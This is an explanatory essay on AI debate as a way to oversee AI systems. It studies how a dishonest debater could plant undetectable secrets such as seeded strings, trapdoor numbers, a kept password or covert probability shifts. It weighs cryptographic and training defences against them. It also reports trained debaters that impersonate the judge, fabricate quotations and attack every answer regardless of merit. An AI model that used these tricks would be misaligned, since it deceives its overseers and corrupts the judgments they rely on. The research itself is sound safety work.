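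| A 1024-bit prime with a hidden polynomial | Less than 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰ | Practically none |

Published steps therefore protect well against planted secrets but poorly against flaws that turn up by chance. Factoring is an intermediate case. A random 2048-bit number sometimes has one huge prime factor and several small ones, so a debater could try recipes until one produced a number it could factor. Its opponent could run the same methods on that number, but might need as much computation as the debater spent on all the numbers it discarded.

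The judge can remove this choice by fixing the recipe in advance or adding randomness that nobody could have predicted. For example, the auditor could file its report, and everyone could then hash the report together with the next lottery draw to decide which 200 claims to check. The auditor would have to be limited to one report, because if it filed several, it could wait for the draw and pick the one that gave the better sample.

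### Constants that nobody explained

The best-known case of an unexplained constant is Dual EC, a method that turns a short random input into a long stream of random-looking numbers. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together. It keeps an internal number *s* and computes *sQ* (*Q* added to itself *s* times) to get its output and *sP* to get the next value of *s*.

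Anyone who knows a number *d* with *P* = *dQ* can take an output and compute *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which gives the next internal number and every output after it. The real method drops a few bits of each output, but an attacker can guess them. There is no known feasible way to compute *sP* from *sQ* without *d*.

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the points got into the standard. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the method at a workshop, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for a random private key. It is easy to compute *d* from that private key. He added that a public procedure could have produced *Q* instead, but "NSA kyboshed this idea". According to Kelsey, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

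Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible back door publicly in August 2007. NIST kept the method, writing that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. That was a poor reason, because the public evidence would have been the same whether the supplier had kept *d* or thrown it away.

In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported that leaked NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST dropped Dual EC from its draft guidance in 2014 and from the final version the next year, but wrote only of concerns that it "might contain a weakness". Bernstein and colleagues call it a back door without qualification. Mathematically, the supplier of *Q* could have held the secret, and the emails and memos make it likely that the NSA did. But nobody has published *d*, so the public can't confirm this directly.

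Juniper Networks used Dual EC in its network equipment with its own points. According to Fried and colleagues, the company announced in December 2015 that an attacker had changed its source code to substitute another point. Because a constant can be replaced in this way, even a well-explained one needs to be checked again when it is used.

If NIST had counted unexplained constants against whoever supplied them, it would have rejected *Q* in 2004 without needing to know *d*. NIST could then easily have generated a new *Q* by a public procedure, as Bernstein and colleagues note.

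In a debate, this rule works better than rejecting every unproved denial. Any of the 990 honest debaters who denied that their random strings had seeds could, if free to choose their strings, hash a published phrase instead, and the judge could then believe them. The 10 who planted strings couldn't do this. The rule still fails when the debate is about a particular string whose maker kept no record. It can also punish an innocent debater for an object that a third party planted, so the judge should treat a violation as a reason to ignore the object, not as proof of a lie.

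### Proving a claim without giving up the secret

An honest debater may have a good reason to keep a secret, such as the factors of a customer's RSA key. A **zero-knowledge proof** lets someone who holds a witness convince a judge that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Proofs that nothing else leaks usually show that the judge could have produced the whole exchange alone.

Suppose the debater claims that cubing is one-to-one for *N* = 55, meaning that no two numbers below 55 have cubes that leave the same remainder when divided by 55. The judge and the debater use a public hash to pick random remainders, and the debater must give a cube root of each. If the hash picks 13, the debater uses its secret exponent to answer 7. The judge learns nothing useful from this pair, because anyone can start from 7 and compute 13.

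A cheat who tried this with *N* = 35 would almost certainly fail. The cubes of 1 and 11 both leave remainder 1 when divided by 35, and only 15 of the 35 remainders have cube roots. The chance of answering all 20 random challenges is (3/7)²⁰, about one in 23 million.

In *Efficient Noninteractive Certification of RSA Moduli and Beyond*, Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues (2018) designed a proof of this property, which the holder of an RSA key can attach to the key. The proof prevents the liar from preparing two inputs with the same output.

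A judge may also want to know that *N* is the product of exactly two distinct primes. One test uses the share of remainders modulo *N* that have square roots, which is about a quarter for a product of two distinct large primes and about an eighth for a product of three. The debater supplies a root for each random remainder that has one, and the judge counts the roots. Other tests check that *N* is not prime and has no repeated factors. *Hashing solutions instead of generating problems* (Auerbach and Poettering, 2018) gives short interactive proofs that cover such properties.

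The judge must not pick the remainders in the square-root test. Suppose *N* = 8051 and the judge secretly squares 7, then asks for a square root of 49. Four numbers qualify: 7, 90, 7961 and 8044. If the debater answers 90, the judge subtracts 7 and gets 83, a factor of 8051. The answer 7961 also reveals the factors, so the judge learns them half the time. The judge would then hold a planted secret, which is another reason to let a public hash choose the remainders.

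A proof that *N* is well formed doesn't show where its factors lie. In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that if one-way functions exist, every claim with a short witness has a zero-knowledge proof. A debater that made *N* can therefore prove, without revealing the factors, that *N* has no factor in a given interval, but only if that is true.

The debater keeps the secret after the proof, so it needs a new proof for each new claim about *N*. Zero-knowledge proofs also can't help an honest debater who claims a string has no seed, because they hide a witness and this debater has none.

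### When the check depends on an outside answer

The proofs about *N* work because the check is a fixed calculation that everyone can write down. Many claims in a debate depend instead on a person's opinion or a laboratory measurement, which theorists model as an oracle that answers questions but whose inner workings can't be inspected. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that assesses from medical records whether an employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to check the assessment without seeing the records, but the check requires a physician to judge them.

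A proof from October 2026 shows that no protocol can do this for every such claim. The hard case is the claim that some row is all zeros in the table of random bits with 2^*m* rows. The only way to learn a bit is to ask the oracle about its row and column.

The proof supposes that a protocol settles the claim correctly and derives a leak:

1. Take a table with no all-zero row, so that the claim is false. About 37% of tables are like this.
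2. A cheating debater picks a random row *w* and runs the honest debater's program. Whenever the program asks about row *w*, the cheat supplies zeros. It passes all other questions to the real oracle.
3. The program then sends the same messages that it would send if row *w* really were all zeros.
4. The judge has to reject these messages for the real table, where the claim is false, and accept them for the table in which row *w* is all zeros.
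5. The two tables differ only in row *w*, so the judge can tell them apart only by asking about that row. To ask, the judge needs its label, which is the witness.

The protocol may make mistakes, so the result is a trade-off between errors and leaks. For large tables, the chances of rejecting a true claim, accepting a false one and leaking a witness must add up to more than 0.36. If the protocol makes each kind of error at most 5% of the time, it leaks a witness at least 26% of the time. Giving the judge more time doesn't help, as long as its running time stays polynomial.

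A second debater doesn't help either. If both debaters know the witness, either one can tell the judge. If only the claimant knows it, Chiesa and colleagues treat the judge and the honest opponent as a single verifier. Any debate that hid the witness from both of them would then be a single-prover protocol that hid it, which the proof rules out. This step requires the honest opponent to run in polynomial time, so the result doesn't cover debates with a more powerful one.

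The theorem doesn't rule out zero-knowledge proofs of claims about the factors of *N*, because those claims need no oracle. Some claims that depend on people's judgements may also have private proofs, since those judgements follow patterns, unlike the bits in a random table. But there is no general method, so an honest debater will sometimes tell the judge "I can't show you that, it's confidential" and have no way to prove its claim privately. A liar can say the same thing, and the judge may have to call both claims unproved.

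### Signed answers

Chiesa and colleagues get around their own result by changing the oracle so that it signs its answers. A digital signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but anyone can check with the matching public key. When a debater asks about row *w*, column 3, the oracle returns the bit and a signature on the question and answer together.

The debater asks for all *m* bits of its row and keeps the signed answers private. It then proves in zero knowledge that it holds a row label and a full set of validly signed zeros for that row. Checking signatures is an ordinary calculation, so the judge never has to ask about the row. The cheating debater in the impossibility proof can't sign the zeros it invents.

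The same method works for any check that uses the oracle, and the judge's work grows only with the logarithm of the check's length. In the published version, one run of the proof might miss a lie up to about three times in four, so the debater has to repeat it. After 128 runs, the chance that they all miss the lie is at most about one in 10¹⁶. The guarantee assumes that cheating debaters have limited computing power and that nobody can find two inputs for which the proof's hash function gives the same output.

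The protocol needs a trustworthy signer, but it doesn't need an honest opponent, and the claimant's argument can be fragile. In the employment example, the physician would sign each judgement, and in a drug trial the laboratory would sign its measurements. The secret stays hidden from the judge but not from the signer, who sees every question. Anyone who stole the signing key could prove false claims, which makes the key a trapdoor for the whole system.

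Signatures also make a signer's mistakes permanent. The theorem treats the oracle's answers as true. If a physician wrongly approves one in a thousand bad assessments, a debater can submit thousands of them, keep the signed mistake and discard the rest, as the auditor did with its samples. A real signer would have to limit how many questions each debater can ask, or publish how many it has answered.

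A signature could also record where an object came from. A device that flips coins could sign each string it produces, and a debater could show the signature to support a claim that the string has no seed. This would help honest debaters who need strings that nobody could predict and so can't use a published recipe. But whoever runs the device could make a string from a seed and sign it, so the judge would have to trust the operator, much as users of Dual EC had to trust whoever supplied *Q*.

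## Debaters trained from the same model

Published recipes and signed answers control objects from outside the debate. Another defence relies on the debaters themselves, by having one network play both sides. The liar's opponent then has the same knowledge and skills as the liar, so it might seem that neither could keep a secret from the other.

### The argument from shared weights

Irving and colleagues gave both debaters the same weights to keep them evenly matched. In analyzing cross-examination, Barnes and colleagues made the stronger assumption that each debater, as a copy of the other, knows everything the other knows. The honest debater then knows in advance how the liar would answer a question or, if the answers vary, how often the liar would give each one.

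The zero-sum reward also gives the network an incentive to expose planted secrets. Suppose it learns to win by planting secrets when it defends false answers. It also plays the other side of those debates, where it loses unless it exposes the secret. As it learns to do so, planting should stop working.

Training both debaters from the same model would let the opponent find the liar's secrets if everything the liar knew came from the weights. But a debater also knows what is in its prompt and what it has worked out since the debate began, including the results of any random choices it made. The opponent's chance of finding a secret depends on where it is held.

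### Secrets in the weights or the question

Suppose the network memorized the prime 83 in training and uses it as a factor of every number it makes. If the liar presents 8051, the opponent, which has the same weights, can try dividing by 83 and show the judge that the remainder is zero. Reusing a prime is risky even against a different model. If the liar publishes 8051 in one debate and 5063 in another, anyone can find their greatest common divisor, 83, with Euclid's algorithm, which is fast even on numbers with hundreds of digits.

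A careful liar could instead derive new primes from a private phrase, the method that let its copies pass planted tests. Here that method helps the opponent, which could derive the same primes because the phrase is in the weights they share.

However, an opponent that has the phrase in its weights may still fail to recall it. The network could learn to use the phrase only when prompted to defend an answer, and might never recall it when prompted to attack one. Training rewards recalling the phrase when attacking but doesn't guarantee it.

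Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar gap between what a critic could work out and what it achieved in debate. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model acts as judge and supplies the reward. At Google DeepMind, they trained one network both to solve math problems and to criticize the solutions. In ordinary debates, the critic's reward stopped rising fairly early. When they instead rewarded the critic for matching the true answers, it learned to classify solutions accurately, so it had the ability. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly.

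If the question contains a secret, both debaters can read it. The developer also has to make sure that the rest of their input matches, because two copies of a network may have different files, search results or notes from earlier sessions. If a seed is in a file that only the liar can open, the opponent can't read the seed.

### Secrets in random choices

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next piece of text at random from a range of likely ones, so two runs on the same prompt usually differ. Many models also write private reasoning, often called a scratchpad, before they answer. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, neither the judge nor the other debater saw the scratchpad. A liar can choose a seed there, publish the string the seed produces, and deny that the string has a seed. The opponent has the same weights and read the same question, but its random choices were different.

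Shared weights still help the opponent if the model is bad at choosing at random. In the toy generator, the seed 37 gives 3957. Suppose the model picks 37 a fifth of the time when choosing a random two-digit number. An opponent that drew ten seeds in the same way would have about an 89% chance of hitting 37, and could then show the judge that it gives 3957. The same approach would work on a 128-bit seed that the model made up unaided, if its choices were predictable enough.

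A liar can prevent this by asking its computer for 128 random bits to use as a seed, which a copy of itself is no more likely to guess than a stranger is. To do this, the liar needs a source of real randomness and a private place to keep the seed, and the developer controls both.

### What the prover-estimator theorem covers

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds even against a prover that knows more than the estimator, which seems to avoid this problem. But the proof lets the estimator consult the prover's strategy, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues define as a deterministic function of the question and the messages so far. All the randomness in the theorem therefore comes from the protocol.

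The paper doesn't discuss a prover that makes private random choices. The argument below is an inference from its definitions, not a published result.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose move is a fixed function of the round number loses every round to an opponent who can query that function. A player who chooses each move by secretly rolling a die loses only a third of the time, because querying a copy of this player produces a new roll.

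Let *r* stand for the prover's private random choices. For each value of *r*, the prover plays a fixed function *A*ᵣ, and by the theorem, some estimator does well against *A*ᵣ. But different values of *r* may need different estimators, and a real estimator has to output its probabilities without knowing *r*.

If the prover can introduce a number of its own, probably no feasible estimator does well for most values of *r*. The prover uses *r* to make two large primes, publishes their product *N*, and says that none of several ranges contains a factor. It profits, as it did in the bet on 8051, unless the estimator's probabilities single out the range with the factor. As with the two ranges for RSA-2048, anyone who could find that range for most numbers could also factor them. Querying the prover doesn't help, because a copy that sees only *N* doesn't have the primes either.

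In the last round, the protocol re-runs the prover without the debate's context to get the facts that the judge checks. This makes the prover use one consistent set of facts, but it doesn't stop the trick, because by then the prover has steered the debate to dividing 8051 by 83. A fresh copy can do that division without knowing why it matters.

The definitions also suggest a fix. If the developer draws the random choices in advance and gives them to both debaters as part of the question, and the prover has no other source of randomness, then the prover's strategy is a function again and the theorem applies.

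### Opening the scratchpad

A developer can get a similar effect by recording what the liar did. The simplest way is to show the opponent the liar's scratchpad and a log of every program it ran. The developer can also save the random numbers used to sample the liar's text. An opponent with the same weights could then replay the liar's run and get the same scratchpad, if the system is exactly reproducible.

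Access to the liar's scratchpad is a strong defence if the liar has no software, because it would have to work out its hash there. If the liar has software, the log of the programs it runs matters more. A short program can choose two primes, multiply them and print only the product, so the log must include the program's random inputs as well as its output.

Opening scratchpads also exposes the honest debater's secrets, which may include a customer's encryption key or the solution to a problem it made up to test its opponent. The developer would have to keep the solution from the fresh copy that takes the test.

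Another drawback is that training would teach liars to write less. When Kenton and colleagues told their solver to give wrong answers, it sometimes revealed this with lines like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". An opponent that could quote such a line would win the debate, so training would discourage writing it. Training might also discourage lying, but leaving out the line is a smaller change than giving up the lie.

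### Running the liar again

Re-running the liar with new random choices can show how often it plants a seed, though it won't recover any seed it used. The developer restarts the liar 100 times from the point just before it published its string and reads the scratchpads. If the liar plants a seed in 90 runs, the judge has good reason to reject its denial that it planted one in the debate. If it never does, the true rate is probably below about 3%.

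The assumption that copies know everything about each other is only partly true. A copy can find out how likely the liar is to have a secret, but it can't know the secret itself. The method fails if the scratchpads leave out what the liar is doing, and it can't identify a rare planted string when the debater usually flips coins honestly.

Doubly-efficient debate already uses copies for a narrower purpose, which is to stop the claimant from choosing the outcomes of random steps in a computation. In the version that Holland and colleagues describe, each debater asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. Suppose the claimant says that a step gives 1 with probability 0.75, and the copies return 0.6 and 0.7. The sum is 1.3, which leaves 0.3, and since this is below 0.75, the step gives 1.

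Neither debater alone can steer the outcome of a random step in the agreed computation. But the claimant can still make private random choices while it prepares its argument.

### What cross-examination catches

Barnes and colleagues let a debater ask a copy of its opponent a question of up to 200 characters. The copy was saved just after the opponent wrote the disputed statement. The debater could ask several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer it liked. The copy didn't know what happened later in the debate, so it couldn't adapt its story. A lying debater therefore had to work out every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself.

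In one example, a debater says there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four. It claims that two of them are "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the claim is true, but the debater has counted 5 twice, because it is also in the lower range. If the range excludes 5, the claim is false, because the only prime in it is 7. Cross-examination makes the debater choose one meaning. Its copy says that the range excludes 5, and the honest debater attacks the count of two.

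The method is good at catching a debater that has no settled answer. If the copies give each of two answers half the time, asking the question ten times produces a contradiction 99.8% of the time. If they give one answer 90% of the time, the figure is 65%, and at 99% it is about 10%.

If the opponent asks whether the 256-bit string has a seed, a liar can have every copy say no, and an honest debater who flipped coins would also say no every time. Cross-examination exposes a lie only when two of a debater's statements conflict, and this lie needs only one statement. Follow-up questions don't help much, because a liar asked how it got the string can say that it flipped coins. The only details it could be asked to remember are the results of the flips, which are the string itself.

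A careless liar may still be caught. The saved copy doesn't know that the string's origin will matter, so one copy might say it flipped coins and another that it hashed a phrase. The opponent can show the judge both answers or ask for the phrase. But a liar can avoid this by settling on one story, and training would reward it for doing so.

A planted secret may give the liar an advantage under cross-examination. Barnes and colleagues worried that the method requires a debater to be consistent with its own copy but unpredictable to its opponent, when all of them are the same network. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates lose unless they make the same move and have no way to coordinate in secret. Barnes and colleagues thought such games have no equilibrium. A liar that planted a seed can coordinate with its saved copy, because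 the copy has the seed too. Both can use it to choose matching answers that the opponent can't predict.

### How often training would find the trick

Training can only reinforce behavior that the network tries. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment in which the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B played both a proposer, which solved competition math problems, and a critic. Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 questions, so a run of 100 steps had 51,200 debates and cost about $250.

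If a proposer planted a secret once in 10,000 debates, it would do so about five times in such a run. If it did so once in a million debates, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing it. The models in this experiment could write at most 768 tokens (pieces of words) in a turn, so they could hardly have computed a hash by writing out the steps. A model that can run code could plant a secret with a few lines of code, and a larger run would give it more chances.

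Rare tricks can also become common gradually. *Research update* points out that reinforcement learning can reach behavior the original model would almost never produce, because each small change to the weights makes the next one possible. A debater might first learn to cite numbers that are tedious to check, then numbers that are infeasible to check, and only later to choose those numbers itself. Each step would have to increase the debater's reward, though.

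In this experiment, the training algorithm scored each proposer by its reward minus the average reward of the eight proposers on the same question. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss 0, one proposer plants a secret and wins, and the other seven win half the time. The average is about 0.56, so the proposer that planted the secret scores about +0.44 and the others about −0.06 on average. If the judge rejects that proposer's unproved claim and it loses, it scores about −0.44, and training discourages the trick.

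The judge's default rule therefore determines whether training pushes debaters toward or away from relying on planted secrets. The table shows how much a debater gains by relying on one when nobody can prove or refute the claim, so the judge applies the default. A draw counts as half a win.

| What the judge does with the unproved denial | Reward for planting | Gain if it would otherwise win 30% of the time | Gain if it would otherwise win 70% of the time |
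|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | 1 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Declares a draw | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Rejects it | 0 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Ignores it and decides on the other evidence | The same as without it | 0 | 0 |

Allowing draws may cause problems besides helping a debater that would otherwise lose. Kenton and colleagues tried debates with draws in preliminary experiments, and the results were no better than those from training without a critic.

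It also matters whether the developer assigns the sides. According to Kenton and colleagues, the debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) had to defend a wrong answer half the time. A debater assigned the wrong answer can win only by misleading the judge, so it would have an incentive to plant a trapdoor. A proposer that chooses its own answer can often win by choosing the right one.

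### What trained debaters learned

None of the recent training runs involved planted secrets, but they show how debaters respond to a judge they can mislead. In *Research update*, the judge was the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy rose during training and ended higher than that of a proposer trained with the same judge but no critic. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

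The critic had learned to condemn every proposal harshly, whether or not it contained a mistake. In the longer version of the debate, it would first call a solution correct and then attack it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Cross-examination might have caught this reversal, since a copy saved after the first critique would still have called the solution correct, but it would have found no inconsistency in a critic that condemned everything from the start. The same dynamics appeared more slowly when the judge was as strong as the debaters. All these results come from a single random seed, and the report describes them as signs of life.

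A critic like this would make accusations of planting worthless. It could easily claim that any random-looking string hides a seed, and the proposer couldn't prove otherwise. The judge would hear the same accusation whether the string was planted or made from coin flips. Early in the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. A judge could learn something from these concessions, but training removes most of them.

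Kenton and colleagues used stronger models and harder problems. Their solver and critic were a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting text that impersonated the judge. It did this in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete and in almost all by 60%. With a critic, the solver didn't do this, and its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and then held up. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

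Their other tests suggest that the reward affects a debater's behavior more than its prompt does. The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to attack every solution, but all of them ended up attacking. When they told the solver to give wrong answers, it obeyed at first, but it soon learned in training to solve the problems correctly because that won more often.

A debater instructed to be honest might still learn to plant secrets if planting won, and one instructed to lie might stop if honesty won more often. The problems studied were math problems with definite answers, where a solver could usually win by being right and a critic could sometimes point out a real mistake. A critic facing a planted string has no mistake to point out. Kenton and colleagues call prompted dishonesty a mild test and leave dishonesty learned in training to later work.

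When the judge was much weaker, the critic made up quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every debate. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left it less room to explain subtle errors.

Researchers disagree on whether the opponent needs to improve alongside the proposer. Kenton and colleagues found that critics they didn't train were no better than having no critic. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found that improving the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. However, the study only imitated training, by generating many answers and keeping the ones that won. This method rarely finds tricks that the original model would almost never try, so the result is weak evidence about whether a fixed critic could keep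 up with a liar that learned to plant secrets.

The argument for giving both debaters the same weights assumes that the opponent learns the liar's tricks as fast as the liar does. With a planted string, even a perfectly trained opponent may have nothing useful to learn. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found, in tests on code and logic puzzles, that debate helped only if the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. An opponent may have no such advantage here, because neither it nor the judge can tell a planted string from a random one.

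### Secrets that don't affect the verdict

A debater could also plant a secret in an answer that deserves to win. Suppose it writes the shop program with an administrator's password, supplies the stored hash and keeps the password to itself. If the judge only asks whether the program does its job, the answer is yes, and training won't discourage the debater from keeping the password.

Holland and colleagues study this kind of freedom. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and does so truthfully, but picks evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. They separate the debater's task of winning from a hidden aim, and ask how far it can pursue that aim without losing. They let a debater randomize its messages and base them on information that others don't see, which the prover-estimator paper does not.

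In the version of doubly-efficient debate where the claimant states probabilities, a claimant that knows a hidden bit can shift every probability slightly up or down depending on the bit's value. The opponent objects only if a stated probability seems to be off by at least 1/(2*d*), where *d* is at least 150. This threshold is about 0.0033 at *d* = 150. Shifts of less than 1/(16*d*), or about 0.0004 at *d* = 150, change the claimant's chance of winning by at most about 1.4 percentage points.

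Each shift reveals almost nothing about the bit, but the information adds up. The amount the judge could learn grows at least in proportion to *TΔ*², where *T* is the number of steps and *Δ* is the size of the shift, until the judge could determine the bit. With a shift of 0.0004, *TΔ*² reaches 1 after about six million steps.

Holland and colleagues also propose a partial remedy. The opponent checks the average error over the last *W* steps to expose shifts too small to notice in one step. A debater that always shifts in the same direction by at least 1/(*d*√*W*) then wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim wins at least 60%. With *W* = 100, the method can catch shifts ten times smaller than 1/*d*, but the judge must do more work.

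A planted secret leaves no such trace, because a stored hash looks the same whether or not the debater kept the password. The opponent, which has the same weights, might suspect what happened, but the zero-sum game rewards it only for changing the verdict. So the judge would have to ask separately whether the debater kept any secrets, and reward the opponent for evidence that it did.

### When debaters have to learn the judge

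The equilibrium arguments also assume that training finds the winning strategies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines this assumption. In its model, the debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides. They face a series of questions, and in each round one debater proposes an answer, both argue, and they learn only the judge's verdict. A round counts as a mistake if the proposed answer was wrong, but nobody tells the debaters when this happens.

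If the debaters knew exactly how the judge decides, a proposer that tried to win every debate would always give the right answer. When they have to learn this, Lechner and colleagues show that some problems are impossible to learn if the debaters oppose each other, but that they would make only a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperated, choosing both sides' arguments to learn as much as possible from the judge's verdicts. Cooperation might suit training, but it would remove the opponent's incentive to expose a lie.

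Their results about a fallible judge bear more directly on planted secrets. For any constant *d* above 1, there are problems that a learner can master with *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong in *k* rounds, every learner makes a number of mistakes on these problems at least proportional to *d* times *k*, which is on the order of 500 when *d* = 5 and *k* = 100. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, it would make 100 mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly than *k*.

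A judge who accepts a false denial about a planted string has misjudged a round. These worst-case results allow the judge's errors to occur anywhere, so they don't predict what a particular training run would do. But the errors caused by planted secrets wouldn't be random, because the liar chooses which debates they occur in.
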